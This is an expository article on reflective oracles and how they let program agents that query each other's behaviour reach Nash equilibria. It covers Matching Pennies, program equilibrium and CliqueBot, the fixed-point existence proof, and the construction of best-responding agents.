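# Reflective oracles and the equilibria of agents that query each other's behaviour

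## The problem before 2015: players who try to predict each other exactly

A reflective oracle is an idealised device from the theory of computation. A program that can flip coins may query it for the probability that another program will give a certain output, and the oracle's answer is correct even when that other program consults the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced the device in *Reflective Oracles* to fill a gap in the foundations of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Each player in a game would like to know what the others will do before it chooses. Even if the players are computer programs with unlimited time and complete knowledge of each other's workings, in some games they cannot all find this out, and game theorists knew why long before 2015.

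The standard example is Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose that both players are deterministic programs with access to each other's full code, and that each predicts the other correctly and acts on the prediction. If the first program plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts tails and so plays tails itself, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. In each of the four possible pairs of choices, the losing program would have won by switching, so the programs cannot both predict correctly and play to win.

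The economist Oskar Morgenstern posed the puzzle in 1928 with Sherlock Holmes, who is on a train to Dover, and Professor Moriarty, who wants to catch him where he gets off. Holmes should get off early if Moriarty expects him at Dover, and stay on if Moriarty expects him to get off early. In a later passage, which Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) reproduces, Morgenstern described an "endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions". He thought that only an arbitrary decision could break the chain, and that the players would then have to foresee that decision too.

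### Why exact prediction fails

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. But if two programs playing Matching Pennies both try this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever chooses a move. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered stopping the simulation after N steps. A program with a large N can then run one with a small N to the end and predict its move. But every program can be predicted by some other program, and two programs with the same N both run out of steps before they can predict each other. More recently, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, gave the risk of infinite recursion as their reason for concentrating on programs that search for proofs about each other.

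A predictor might instead study the other program's code without running it, but a second argument, called diagonalisation, shows that this cannot work in general. Suppose a program P always finishes and, given the code of any program that outputs 0 or 1, correctly predicts its output. Then one can write a program L that applies P to L's own code and outputs the opposite of P's prediction. P is wrong about L, so P cannot exist. The argument does not rule out a simulator that is right about every program that finishes, because a simulator need not always finish. If L uses a simulator in place of P, L simulates itself simulating itself without end and never produces an output.

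The second player in Matching Pennies has good reason to be a program like L, because it wins by predicting the first player's move and doing the opposite.

In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) imagined that players exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete designs, before the game begins. A universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program from its description, can then predict the opposing machine. But he argued, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, that no machine can forecast its opponents without error and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is in this sense an unattainable ideal. A player's prediction affects its own choice, and the opponent's choice depends on that choice, whereas an onlooker can run a program without changing it.

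Even computing power that no real computer could have does not help. An oracle is a black box that answers any question of a certain type in a single step, and a halting oracle tells whether a given ordinary program ever finishes. With one, a player could predict any ordinary program by checking whether it finishes and, if it does, running it. But a player that consults the oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle's answers do not cover an opponent that also consults it. Fallenstein and colleagues note that a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another such machine. As before, the reason is that a machine that could do so could also predict itself and then do the opposite.

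A stronger oracle can decide halting for machines that use the first oracle, but not for players who consult the stronger oracle itself. Repeating this step does not solve the problem, because machines can still only predict machines with weaker oracles, while Matching Pennies requires two players with equally strong oracles to predict each other.

### Nash equilibrium

Classical game theory has a solution to Matching Pennies, which it reaches by leaving the players' computations out. It starts from a *normal-form game*: a finite list of players, a finite set of actions for each, and for each a utility function, which assigns that player a payoff for every combination of actions. In the terms that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer use in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. When it gives positive probability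 to more than one action it is a *mixed strategy*. A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the other players, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. For two players with utility functions u₁ and u₂, the pair (s₁, s₂) is a Nash equilibrium if

u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(t, s₂) for every strategy t of player 1, and

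u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₂(s₁, t) for every strategy t of player 2.

Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies chooses heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The first player wins with probability q if it plays heads and 1 − q if it plays tails, so it strictly prefers one of them unless q = 1/2. The second wins with probability 1 − p if it plays heads and p if it plays tails, so it strictly prefers one of them unless p = 1/2. A player with a strict preference would play that side for certain, and the other would then exploit it. The only equilibrium is therefore p = q = 1/2, where each player correctly expects the other to play heads half the time and neither gains by changing. The contradiction disappears because the players predict a probability, which need not be 0 or 1. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

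The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the usual motive for mixing, which is that a player whom the opponent can predict will lose. It also records disagreement over whether the probabilities in a mixed strategy mean that the player really randomises or represent the opponents' uncertainty about what the player will do. Neither interpretation explains how a deterministic program could arrive at 1/2.

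Fallenstein and colleagues make the more basic objection that a normal-form game lists its players explicitly, and the definition of equilibrium treats them differently from everything else in the world. Real players are physical objects, no more fundamental than rocks or clouds. An agent that works out the consequences of its actions should be able to reason about another agent it encounters as it reasons about the weather. Modelling this with ordinary programs brings back the regress. The regress can also arise without source code. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe it among players who only have beliefs about each other's strategies, since each player's strategy presumably depends on its beliefs about the others.

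Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) offers a partial solution. He asked whether a machine that reads its opponent's code could give a best response to every possible opponent. Because a machine may run forever, he gave each player a default action, which the player takes if its machine never halts. If the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium, each player has such a machine. It computes the opponent's action and plays a best response. If the opponent's machine never halts, neither does this one, so both players take their defaults, which are best responses to each other. Matching Pennies has no pure-strategy equilibrium, so this construction cannot work for both players, whatever the defaults. For another small game, Rubinstein described an opponent that computes the first machine's action and then plays so that this action is not a best response. The first player therefore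 has no machine that gives a best response to every opponent.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players whose algorithms are common knowledge can act rationally if they play only games from a restricted, solvable class and face only opponents whose algorithms are also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Getting the players to an equilibrium would not necessarily do them any good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A version with simple arithmetic gives each player twice the other's probability of cooperating, minus its own. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, the payoffs are

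u₁ = 2q − p and u₂ = 2p − q.

Cooperating thus costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. For definite choices, a player's own payoffs are as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Whatever q is, player 1 does best with p = 0, because p enters its payoff only as a cost. The same holds for player 2, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players get 0. They would both get 1 by cooperating. One outcome *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one, and an outcome is a *Pareto optimum* if no other outcome dominates it. Mutual cooperation is a Pareto optimum here and mutual defection is not. (The outcome in which one player defects alone is also a Pareto optimum, since any change would cost the defector something.)

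No regress arises in this game if a player only looks for its best action. Howard remarks that a program that starts to simulate its opponent might abandon the attempt, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Access to the opponent's code can still change the outcome if a program uses it for something other than predicting the opponent's move.

### Programs that read each other

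In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other programs' code and then picks an action in the original game, called the *base game*. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player can gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest program that makes good use of the opponent's code cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Recent papers call it CliqueBot. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), R. Preston McAfee (1984) and Howard were the first to show that it sustains cooperation, and Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later showed it again. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate and get 1. If one player submits anything else, even a program that differs by one character, CliqueBot defects and that player gets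 at most 0. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, but so are two programs that always defect.

CliqueBot always finishes because it compares two texts and does not simulate anything. Rubinstein contrasts its rule, "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me", with a more natural one, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C". He objects that the more natural rule is not an algorithm and does not determine what happens when both players adopt it, since they satisfy it whether they both cooperate or both defect. CliqueBot's rule does not have these problems.

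Howard calculated how the copy-recognising program would score in a tournament against unconditional defectors. In his version of the game, players get 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. With five players of each kind, all meeting each other once, every defector scores 9 points and every copy-recogniser scores 13, because copy-recognisers earn an extra point in each of their four meetings with each other.

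Text comparison supports many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) proved a *folk theorem* for these equilibria. A combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when independent strategies in the base game can produce it and it gives each player at least its minimax value, the most the player can get when the others act to minimize its payoff. The programs in the proof play the desired strategies if all the texts are identical, and punish any single player whose text differs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the minimax value is 0, so player 1 can always cooperate in equilibrium while player 2 cooperates half the time, for payoffs of 0 and 1.5. The theorem does not single out the fair outcome, or even a Pareto optimum.

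Its equilibria are also fragile. Cooper and colleagues point out that if someone from another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other, though each would cooperate with its own copies. Howard had seen the problem in his own BASIC program, where a few extra spaces in one line would make a new type. He suggested that a program might compare only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that otherwise different programs could recognise each other. But that subroutine would still have to match exactly, and he left open how a program could cooperate with a wider range of opponents without letting them exploit it.

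## What a reflective oracle is and why one exists

CliqueBot makes no predictions, so it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Reflective oracles came out of an attempt to make prediction possible. Mixed strategies had removed the contradiction in Matching Pennies, and *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014), a post on an online research forum, tried the same approach with a device that answers questions about itself. The post defined a function θ that takes two mutually exclusive sentences in the language of set theory and returns a number between 0 and 1. The number is 0 if the first sentence is true, 1 if the second is true, and anything in that range if neither is. The sentences may mention θ itself, as long as a true sentence stays true when θ changes very slightly. An agent with two actions can apply θ to the sentences "the first action is strictly better" and "the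 second action is strictly better", and take the second action with the probability that θ returns. The agent then always takes the better action if there is one, and may randomise if the two are equally good.

In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano suggested a version that uses programs instead of sentences, which computer scientists would find easier to follow. He had discussed the idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. Christiano's oracle takes a program and a whole number n, and returns an estimate, possibly a random one, within 1/n of the probability that the program outputs 1. Fallenstein then replaced the estimate with a yes-or-no answer about whether the probability exceeds a threshold. jessicata's *Forum Digest* (2015) lists the later versions on the forum, which differ mostly in how the oracle treats programs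 that may run forever. Later work builds on the definition in the 2015 paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano.

### The definition

A *probabilistic oracle machine* is a program that can flip coins and put yes-or-no questions to an oracle O while it runs. The coins may have any rational probability of heads. A *query* is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number from 0 to 1 and M is a probabilistic oracle machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. It stands for the question whether M outputs 1 with probability above the threshold p. Let P(M = 1) be the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. The oracle is *reflective* if two conditions hold for every query:

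- if P(M = 1) > p, O answers 1 with certainty;
- if P(M = 1) < p, O answers 0 with certainty.

When P(M = 1) equals p exactly, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 0, answer 1, or choose between them at random with any probabilities.

These conditions are circular because M may itself query O. The oracle's answers affect how M behaves, and M's behaviour determines which answers are correct, so we cannot construct the oracle by first working out what every machine does and then recording the results. A reflective oracle is therefore a *fixed point*, an assignment of probabilities that is reproduced when every machine acts on it.

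Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they concern the same query. The probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query then describes the oracle completely. If the oracle always gave the same answer to a repeated query, a player in Matching Pennies could make the same query as its opponent, learn which answer the opponent received, and win every time.

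A reflective oracle answers whether a machine's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given threshold. Its answers are reliable unless the threshold equals that probability, so it comes close to giving exact probabilities. An oracle that reported exact probabilities could not exist, because a machine could look up its own probability of outputting 1 and then act to make the report wrong.

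### The liar and the self-confirming machine

A program can refer to its own code by a standard technique called quining, so a machine can query the oracle about itself. The liar L queries (L, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. It is the program from the previous section's diagonal argument, with the oracle in place of the predictor. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

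Suppose that 1 − x is above 1/2. By the first condition the oracle must answer 1 for certain, so x = 1 and the liar never outputs 1, which is a contradiction. Now suppose that 1 − x is below 1/2. The oracle must answer 0 for certain, so x = 0 and the liar always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. The liar then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which equals the threshold, so the oracle is free to answer at random. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/2 here. No reflective oracle can therefore be deterministic.

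Other machines can still predict the liar very well, because the oracle always answers 1 to (L, 0.49) and 0 to (L, 0.51). For a liar with some other threshold p, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1 − p, so the machine outputs 1 with probability p.

A machine S that queries (S, 1/2) and repeats the answer behaves differently. It outputs 1 with probability x, so a high x tends to make the oracle answer 1, and a low x tends to make it answer 0. The table compares the two machines.

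| Probability x of the answer 1 | Liar: correct answer | Liar: consistent? | Self-confirming machine: correct answer | Self-confirming machine: consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |
| between 0 and 1/2 | 1 | no | 0 | no |
| 1/2 | either | yes | either | yes |
| between 1/2 and 1 | 0 | no | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | yes |

S outputs 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on which reflective oracle it uses, and the definition does not favour any of these values. Reflective oracles are therefore not unique, and the code of S alone does not determine what S will do.

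### Estimating and copying a probability

Although each answer is only 0 or 1, a machine can estimate P(M = 1) as closely as it likes by binary search. It starts with the threshold 1/2 and then tries the middle of whichever half remains. If P(M = 1) is 0.3, the query at 1/2 returns 0, which leaves the interval from 0 to 1/2. The query at 1/4 returns 1, and those at 3/8 and 5/16 return 0, so after four queries the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to a width of less than a thousandth.

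If the search queries the exact probability, the answer may be random. Wyeth and colleagues observe that the search may therefore proceed differently on different runs, but it always has the correct limit. For the liar, the first query at 1/2 may return either answer. If it returns 1, the search continues between 1/2 and 1, and every later answer is 0, so the estimate falls back towards 1/2. If it returns 0, every later answer is 1, and the estimate rises towards 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues also stress that the search uses only M's description and never runs M, so it cannot start the regress of machines that simulate each other.

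A machine can also output 1 with exactly the same probability as M, without ever computing that probability exactly. Wyeth and colleagues prove this by combining the binary search with a random number. When there are only two possible outputs, a simple procedure works. In each round, the machine makes the next query of the binary search and flips a fair coin, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the coin matches the oracle's answer, the machine goes on to the next round. Otherwise, it outputs the oracle's answer and halts.

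To see why this works, note that the answers 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on in the example are the binary digits of 0.3. The machine halts in round k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and it then outputs the kth digit. Its total probability of outputting 1 is therefore

1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 0.3.

The coin ends the procedure with probability 1/2 in each round, so the machine makes two queries on average and halts with probability 1 whatever oracle it uses.

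If a machine uses the oracle to copy its own probability of outputting 1, the definition allows that probability to be any number from 0 to 1. For example, if the oracle's answers give the binary digits of 0.3, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, so the answers are correct.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The liar and the self-confirming machine each involve one query. A reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many, about machines that may depend on each other in any pattern. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the non-obvious result that all the answers can be correct together.

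Their proof describes a candidate oracle by two functions. The number query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p), and eval(M) is meant to be the probability that M outputs 1. At the outset these are arbitrary numbers from 0 to 1, and they need not fit each other. The proof then sets out how to correct them. Given a pair (query, eval), a corrected pair (query′, eval′) must satisfy the following rule for the oracle's answers:

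- if eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1;
- if eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0;
- if eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) may be any number from 0 to 1.

The rules for eval′ depend on a machine's next computation step. Here, a machine's description includes the current contents of its memory, so a machine that has taken one step counts as a new machine. In the table, N, N₀ and N₁ are the new machines after one step.

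| Next step of M | Value of eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary computation step, leading to N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip, leading to N₁ with probability r and otherwise to N₀ | r · eval(N₁) + (1 − r) · eval(N₀) |
| A query (K, p), leading to N₁ after the answer 1 and to N₀ after the answer 0 | x · eval(N₁) + (1 − x) · eval(N₀), where x = query(K, p) |
| Halting with output 1 | 1 |
| Halting with output 0 | 0 |
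| Halting with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |

For example, if the answer to its query is 1, the liar moves to a state that will output 0, and if the answer is 0, it moves to a state that will output 1. These states have values 0 and 1, so the third row gives the liar the value x · 0 + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x, as before.

Let f(query, eval) be the set of all corrected pairs that the rules permit, which may contain more than one pair because the rules sometimes leave a choice. A fixed point is a pair that belongs to its own set of corrections, so it already obeys all the rules. At a fixed point, the rule for query is the definition of a reflective oracle with eval(M) in place of P(M = 1). It remains to show that eval(M) = P(M = 1).

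For every number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. For T = 0 this only means that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. If it holds for some T, applying the rules in the table once more shows that it holds for T + 1. As T grows, the lower bound rises to P(M = 1) and the upper bound falls to 1 − P(M = 0). If M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, these limits are equal, so eval(M) = P(M = 1).

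The proof treats eval as a separate unknown, rather than computing it by running M with the oracle's answers, because the probabilities from running M can jump. For example, a machine might repeat one query until it receives the answer 1, and then output 1. If each query returns 1 with positive probability x, however small, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1. If x is 0, it runs forever. A fixed-point proof does not work when the machines' behaviour jumps like this. The one-step rules avoid such jumps because each rule uses at most three numbers and only adds and multiplies them.

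### What Kakutani's theorem contributes

A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some pair satisfies all the rules. For a single query, we can draw the argument as a graph with the current value of x on the horizontal axis and the corrected value on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal. For the liar, the graph is at height 1 when x is below 1/2 and at height 0 when x is above 1/2. At x = 1/2 the rules permit every value from 0 to 1, so the graph includes a vertical line there, which meets the diagonal at 1/2. Without that line, the graph would jump over the diagonal. The graph for the self-confirming machine goes from height 0 up to height 1 and meets the diagonal three times, at 0, 1/2 and 1.

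Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps that may assign a set of values to each point. Game theorists use it to prove that Nash equilibria exist. The proof that a reflective oracle exists needs a version for infinitely many dimensions, which Ky Fan published in 1952. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) states this version in full. Let A be a non-empty, convex and compact subset of a locally convex topological vector space. For each point a in A, let f(a) be a non-empty, convex and compact subset of A, and suppose that the graph of f is closed. Then some point a belongs to f(a).

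Each of these conditions can be checked for the oracle:

- *The space A.* There are only countably many machines and rational thresholds, so a candidate oracle is a countable list of numbers from 0 to 1. Lists of real numbers form a space of the required type, if convergence means that each entry converges separately. The average of two candidates is again a candidate, which makes A convex. Compactness follows from Tychonoff's theorem, according to which any product of compact sets, here intervals, is compact.
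- *The sets f(a).* Each rule either fixes a number or allows the whole interval from 0 to 1. The set of corrections is therefore never empty, contains all its limit points, and contains every weighted average of its members.
- *The closed graph.* Suppose that a sequence of candidates converges, and that a sequence of corrections, one for each candidate, converges too. The limit of the corrections must then be a permitted correction of the limit of the candidates.

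The last condition takes the most work to check. The rules for eval′ still hold in the limit because they involve only sums and products. For query′, suppose that eval(M) is above p in the limit. Then eval(M) is above p for all candidates from some point on, so their corrections all have the value 1, and so does the limit of the corrections. The case below p is the same with 0 in place of 1. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, the rules permit any value.

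The theorem therefore depends on the oracle being free to randomize when eval(M) equals p. Candidates with eval(M) slightly above p require the answer 1, and candidates with eval(M) slightly below p require 0. Sequences of both kinds can converge to the same candidate, with eval(M) equal to p, so a closed graph must permit both answers there. Convexity then requires every probability in between, which is exactly the range the definition allows.

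Wyeth and colleagues add a technical step missing from the 2015 proof. Using sequences to check that a graph is closed is valid only in certain spaces, and they show that this space is one of them because it is metrizable, meaning that one can define distances in it that give the same notion of convergence.

The theorem does not show how to find the fixed point, and Leike and colleagues note that the proof uses the axiom of choice. They also give a constructive proof, which yields a *limit-computable* reflective oracle. This means that an algorithm can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but its output never shows how close the approximation is.

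### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove existence in part (i) of their result and a stronger statement in part (ii). For any oracle O, reflective or not, and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that satisfies the two conditions for every query in R and answers all other queries with the same probabilities as O. Part (i) is the case where R contains all queries. The proof needs just one more rule, that query′(M, p) always has the value O prescribes when the query is outside R. Because this value is constant, the convexity and closed graph properties still hold.

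The answers outside R can be false, since they are not required to match what the machines do. But sometimes one can choose answers in advance that are sure to be true. Wyeth and colleagues consider a set of machines that query the oracle only about members of the set. If the prescribed answers about these machines are correct for O, they remain correct for O′, because these machines receive the same answers from both oracles. If R also contains all queries about other machines, O′ is reflective everywhere. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

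The self-confirming machine S is a set of this kind by itself, since its only query concerns S. We can set the probability that S outputs 1 to 0, 1/2 or 1 and answer all queries about S accordingly. The theorem guarantees that some reflective oracle gives these answers, so all three possibilities occur. The same method works for the machine that copies its own probability, with any number from 0 to 1, so there are uncountably many reflective oracles. For the liar, it works only with probability 1/2, because no other value would be correct. Fallenstein and colleagues use part (ii) to find a reflective oracle for any chosen Nash equilibrium of a game.

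### Machines that may not halt

So far every query has concerned a machine that halts with probability 1. This restriction is inconvenient because there is no general way to tell which machines meet it. For example, a predictor might draw a program at random, run it, and use the output as its forecast, but some of the programs it could draw never produce an output.

The proof already covers such machines. For a machine that may run forever, it shows only that

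P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Then eval(M) is some number from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below this number and 0 at every threshold above it, as if M always halted and output 1 with probability eval(M). In effect, the oracle divides the 0.2 probability of running forever between the two outputs. This division is arbitrary. For example, if a machine alternates forever between states N₀ and N₁, the rules require only that eval(N₀) = eval(N₁), and the shared value can be any number from 0 to 1.

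Definitions differ in how the oracle's answers may vary with the threshold p. Leike and colleagues require the answer 1 if P(M = 1) > p and 0 if P(M = 0) > 1 − p, and they allow any answer in between. In the example, the oracle could answer at random at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.5. A binary search could then end at different numbers on different runs, so Leike and colleagues take the average of these numbers as M's completed probability. Wyeth and colleagues require a single cut-off with deterministic answers on both sides, and call such an oracle a *step reflective oracle*. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) also adopts this convention. The two definitions agree for machines that halt with probability 1.

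*Multibit reflective oracles* (January 2015) also covered machines that write a stream of bits. Queries were about the probability that the stream begins with a given string, and if a machine stopped writing, the oracle filled in the rest. Soon afterwards, Fallenstein noticed in *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* (2015) that queries about one bit suffice. The machine takes all the earlier bits as input and outputs only the next one. The oracle then supplies the probability of each bit given those before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole string. For instance, the probability of 101 is the probability that the first bit is 1, times the probability that 0 follows 1, times the probability that 1 follows 10.

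### More than two outputs

When a player has more than two actions, querying the oracle about each one separately can give probabilities that add up to more than 1 if a machine may not halt. Suppose a machine outputs a, b and c with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and runs forever with probability 0.4. If the oracle could treat each output separately, it might assign the whole missing 0.4 to each of them. The resulting probabilities would be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 1.8.

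Wyeth and colleagues prevent this by requiring one consistent set of cut-offs. In their definition a query consists of a machine T, an input x, a threshold p and a possible output α. An oracle is reflective if for every T and x there are numbers q_α, one for each output, such that:

- the numbers q_α add up to 1;
- each q_α is at least the probability that T outputs α on input x, and at most 1 minus the probability that T gives one of the other outputs;
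- the oracle answers 1 if p < q_α and 0 if p > q_α.

At p = q_α the oracle may answer at random. The upper limit in the second requirement is redundant, since it follows from the lower limits and the sum. In the example, the completed probabilities could be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The existence proof needs only a small change. For each machine, eval is now a list of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The set of such lists is again convex and compact, and the rules in the table keep eval′ inside it because they take weighted averages. Wyeth and colleagues also allow players to have different sets of actions. They keep one oracle and require the numbers to add up to 1 within each set of actions. Giving each player a separate oracle would not work, because the oracles would have to answer questions about each other.

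### Why this does not solve the halting problem

A reflective oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs, but its answers need not reveal whether a program finishes. Let W be a machine that runs some ordinary program and outputs 1 if the program finishes. If the program does finish, the oracle must answer 1 to the query (W, 1/2). If the program runs forever, W has no output, so all of its probability is missing and the oracle may assign it in any way. The oracle may therefore answer 1 in this case too, so an answer of 1 doesn't show that the program finishes.

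Some reflective oracles can also reveal whether ordinary programs halt. These programs make no queries, so one can fix the oracle's answers about them in advance and count all their missing probability as output 0. The oracle then answers 1 to (W, 1/2) exactly when the program finishes. An early version from the forum was designed with a similar power, because it answered 0 to any question about a machine unless that machine halted with every possible oracle. These oracles decide halting because of an extra choice that reflectivity does not require. No choice would extend this to all machines that use the oracle itself because, as Fallenstein explains in *Multibit reflective oracles*, a machine could query the oracle about whether it runs forever, and then run forever exactly when the answer is no.

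Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can decide halting for ordinary programs with every reflective oracle. Suppose such a machine T existed, outputting 1 with probability above 1/2 if a given program halts and below 1/2 if it does not. T would have to work with their limit-computable oracle O. Querying O about T at the threshold 1/2 would then determine with certainty whether a given ordinary program halts. One could then compute O's own probabilities to any desired precision, because whether an approximation to them will ever again move by more than a given amount is a halting question.

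One could then build a machine D that computes, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers 1 to the query (D, 1/2). D outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D uses no randomness, so it always gives the same output, and O must answer (D, 1/2) with certainty. The probability is therefore 0 or 1, and D can tell which with a precision of 1/3. But D then does the opposite of what O predicts, which is a contradiction, so T cannot exist. The liar L avoids this contradiction because it receives only one random answer, whereas D would compute the probability behind that answer.

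## How best-responding agents with a reflective oracle reach Nash equilibrium

A reflective oracle only answers queries, so a player needs a rule for turning its answers into choices. Fallenstein and colleagues found one that needs a single query when there are two actions. Their agent is a *best responder*, which takes the behaviour of everything else, including the other players, as given and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. This is the rule of *causal decision theory*, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, evaluates an option by what it causes and disregards what it is merely evidence for.

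### Building the agent

The agent models its surroundings with a *world program* W, a probabilistic oracle machine that simulates the environment and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is unsure about the laws of physics or the initial state of the world, W first draws a hypothesis according to the agent's probabilities and then simulates it. The agent A is also a program, which W runs during the simulation. In an example from the 2015 paper, W returns $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1.

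To compare its actions, the agent needs a second program, W_A(a), which runs W with a in place of A's output to show what would happen if the agent took action a. For example, if the agent is a robot in a simulated world, W_A(a) replaces the signal from the robot's decision-making component with a and leaves everything else unchanged. Running W_A with the action A actually chooses must give the same result as running W.

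A utility function u assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. Any other finite scale would work, because shifting and rescaling utilities does not change which action is best. Let U(a) be the expected utility of the outcome of W_A(a). The agent should take action 1 if U(1) > U(0) and action 0 if U(1) < U(0). If the two are equal, it may take either action or choose at random.

The agent cannot find U(0) and U(1) by running W_A many times and averaging the results, because two agents that did this to each other would never finish. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore use a third program, the comparison machine E. It runs W_A(1) and W_A(0) once each, looks up the utilities u(1) and u(0) of the two outcomes, and outputs 1 with probability

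(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

The difference between the utilities ranges from −1 to 1, so this is always from 0 to 1. Agent A queries the oracle with (E, 1/2) and returns the answer as its action.

In the example, suppose that $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 3/4. E then outputs 1 with probability (3/4 − 1 + 1)/2 = 3/8. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle answers 0, and the agent gets $20. The agent only gives E's description to the oracle and never runs E itself, so it always halts after one query, and other programs can safely run it.

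### Why the agent chooses correctly

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that A maximises expected utility exactly when the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). The utilities that E looks up may vary from run to run, but averaging over all runs gives

P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

This is above 1/2 when action 1 is better, below 1/2 when action 0 is better, and equal to 1/2 when they tie. The table lists what each side of the theorem requires.

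| Expected utilities | What a best responder must do | P(E = 1) | What a reflective oracle must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| U(1) > U(0) | take action 1 | above 1/2 | 1 |
| U(1) < U(0) | take action 0 | below 1/2 | 0 |
| U(1) = U(0) | either, or randomise | exactly 1/2 | either, or randomise |

The agent's action is the oracle's answer, so the second and fourth columns state the same requirement.

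A single query at 1/2 always returns an answer, and in a tie either answer is acceptable. Wyeth and colleagues point out that estimating U(0) and U(1) by binary search and taking the action with the larger value does not deal with ties. If the two utilities are equal, no finite number of queries will establish it, so the agent would refine its estimates forever. Exact ties might be rare for an agent that faces only money and weather, but a player who mixes two actions in a Nash equilibrium must be exactly indifferent between them.

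With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on, using a separate comparison machine for each pair. This takes one query fewer than the number of actions. If several actions tie for best, the oracle's random answers can still produce any mixture of them. To give three equally good actions probability 1/3 each, the oracle can favour action 1 over action 0 with probability 1/2, and then favour action 2 over the winner with probability 1/3.

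### From one agent to several

The construction stays the same when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Suppose there are n agents with two actions each, and a program F maps their actions to an outcome. The world program returns F(A₁, …, Aₙ), where Aᵢ is the action agent i outputs. To compute the outcome if agent i took action a, the program Wᵢ(a) replaces Aᵢ with a and runs the other agents as usual. Each agent has its own utility function uᵢ and comparison machine Eᵢ, and returns the oracle's answer to (Eᵢ, 1/2).

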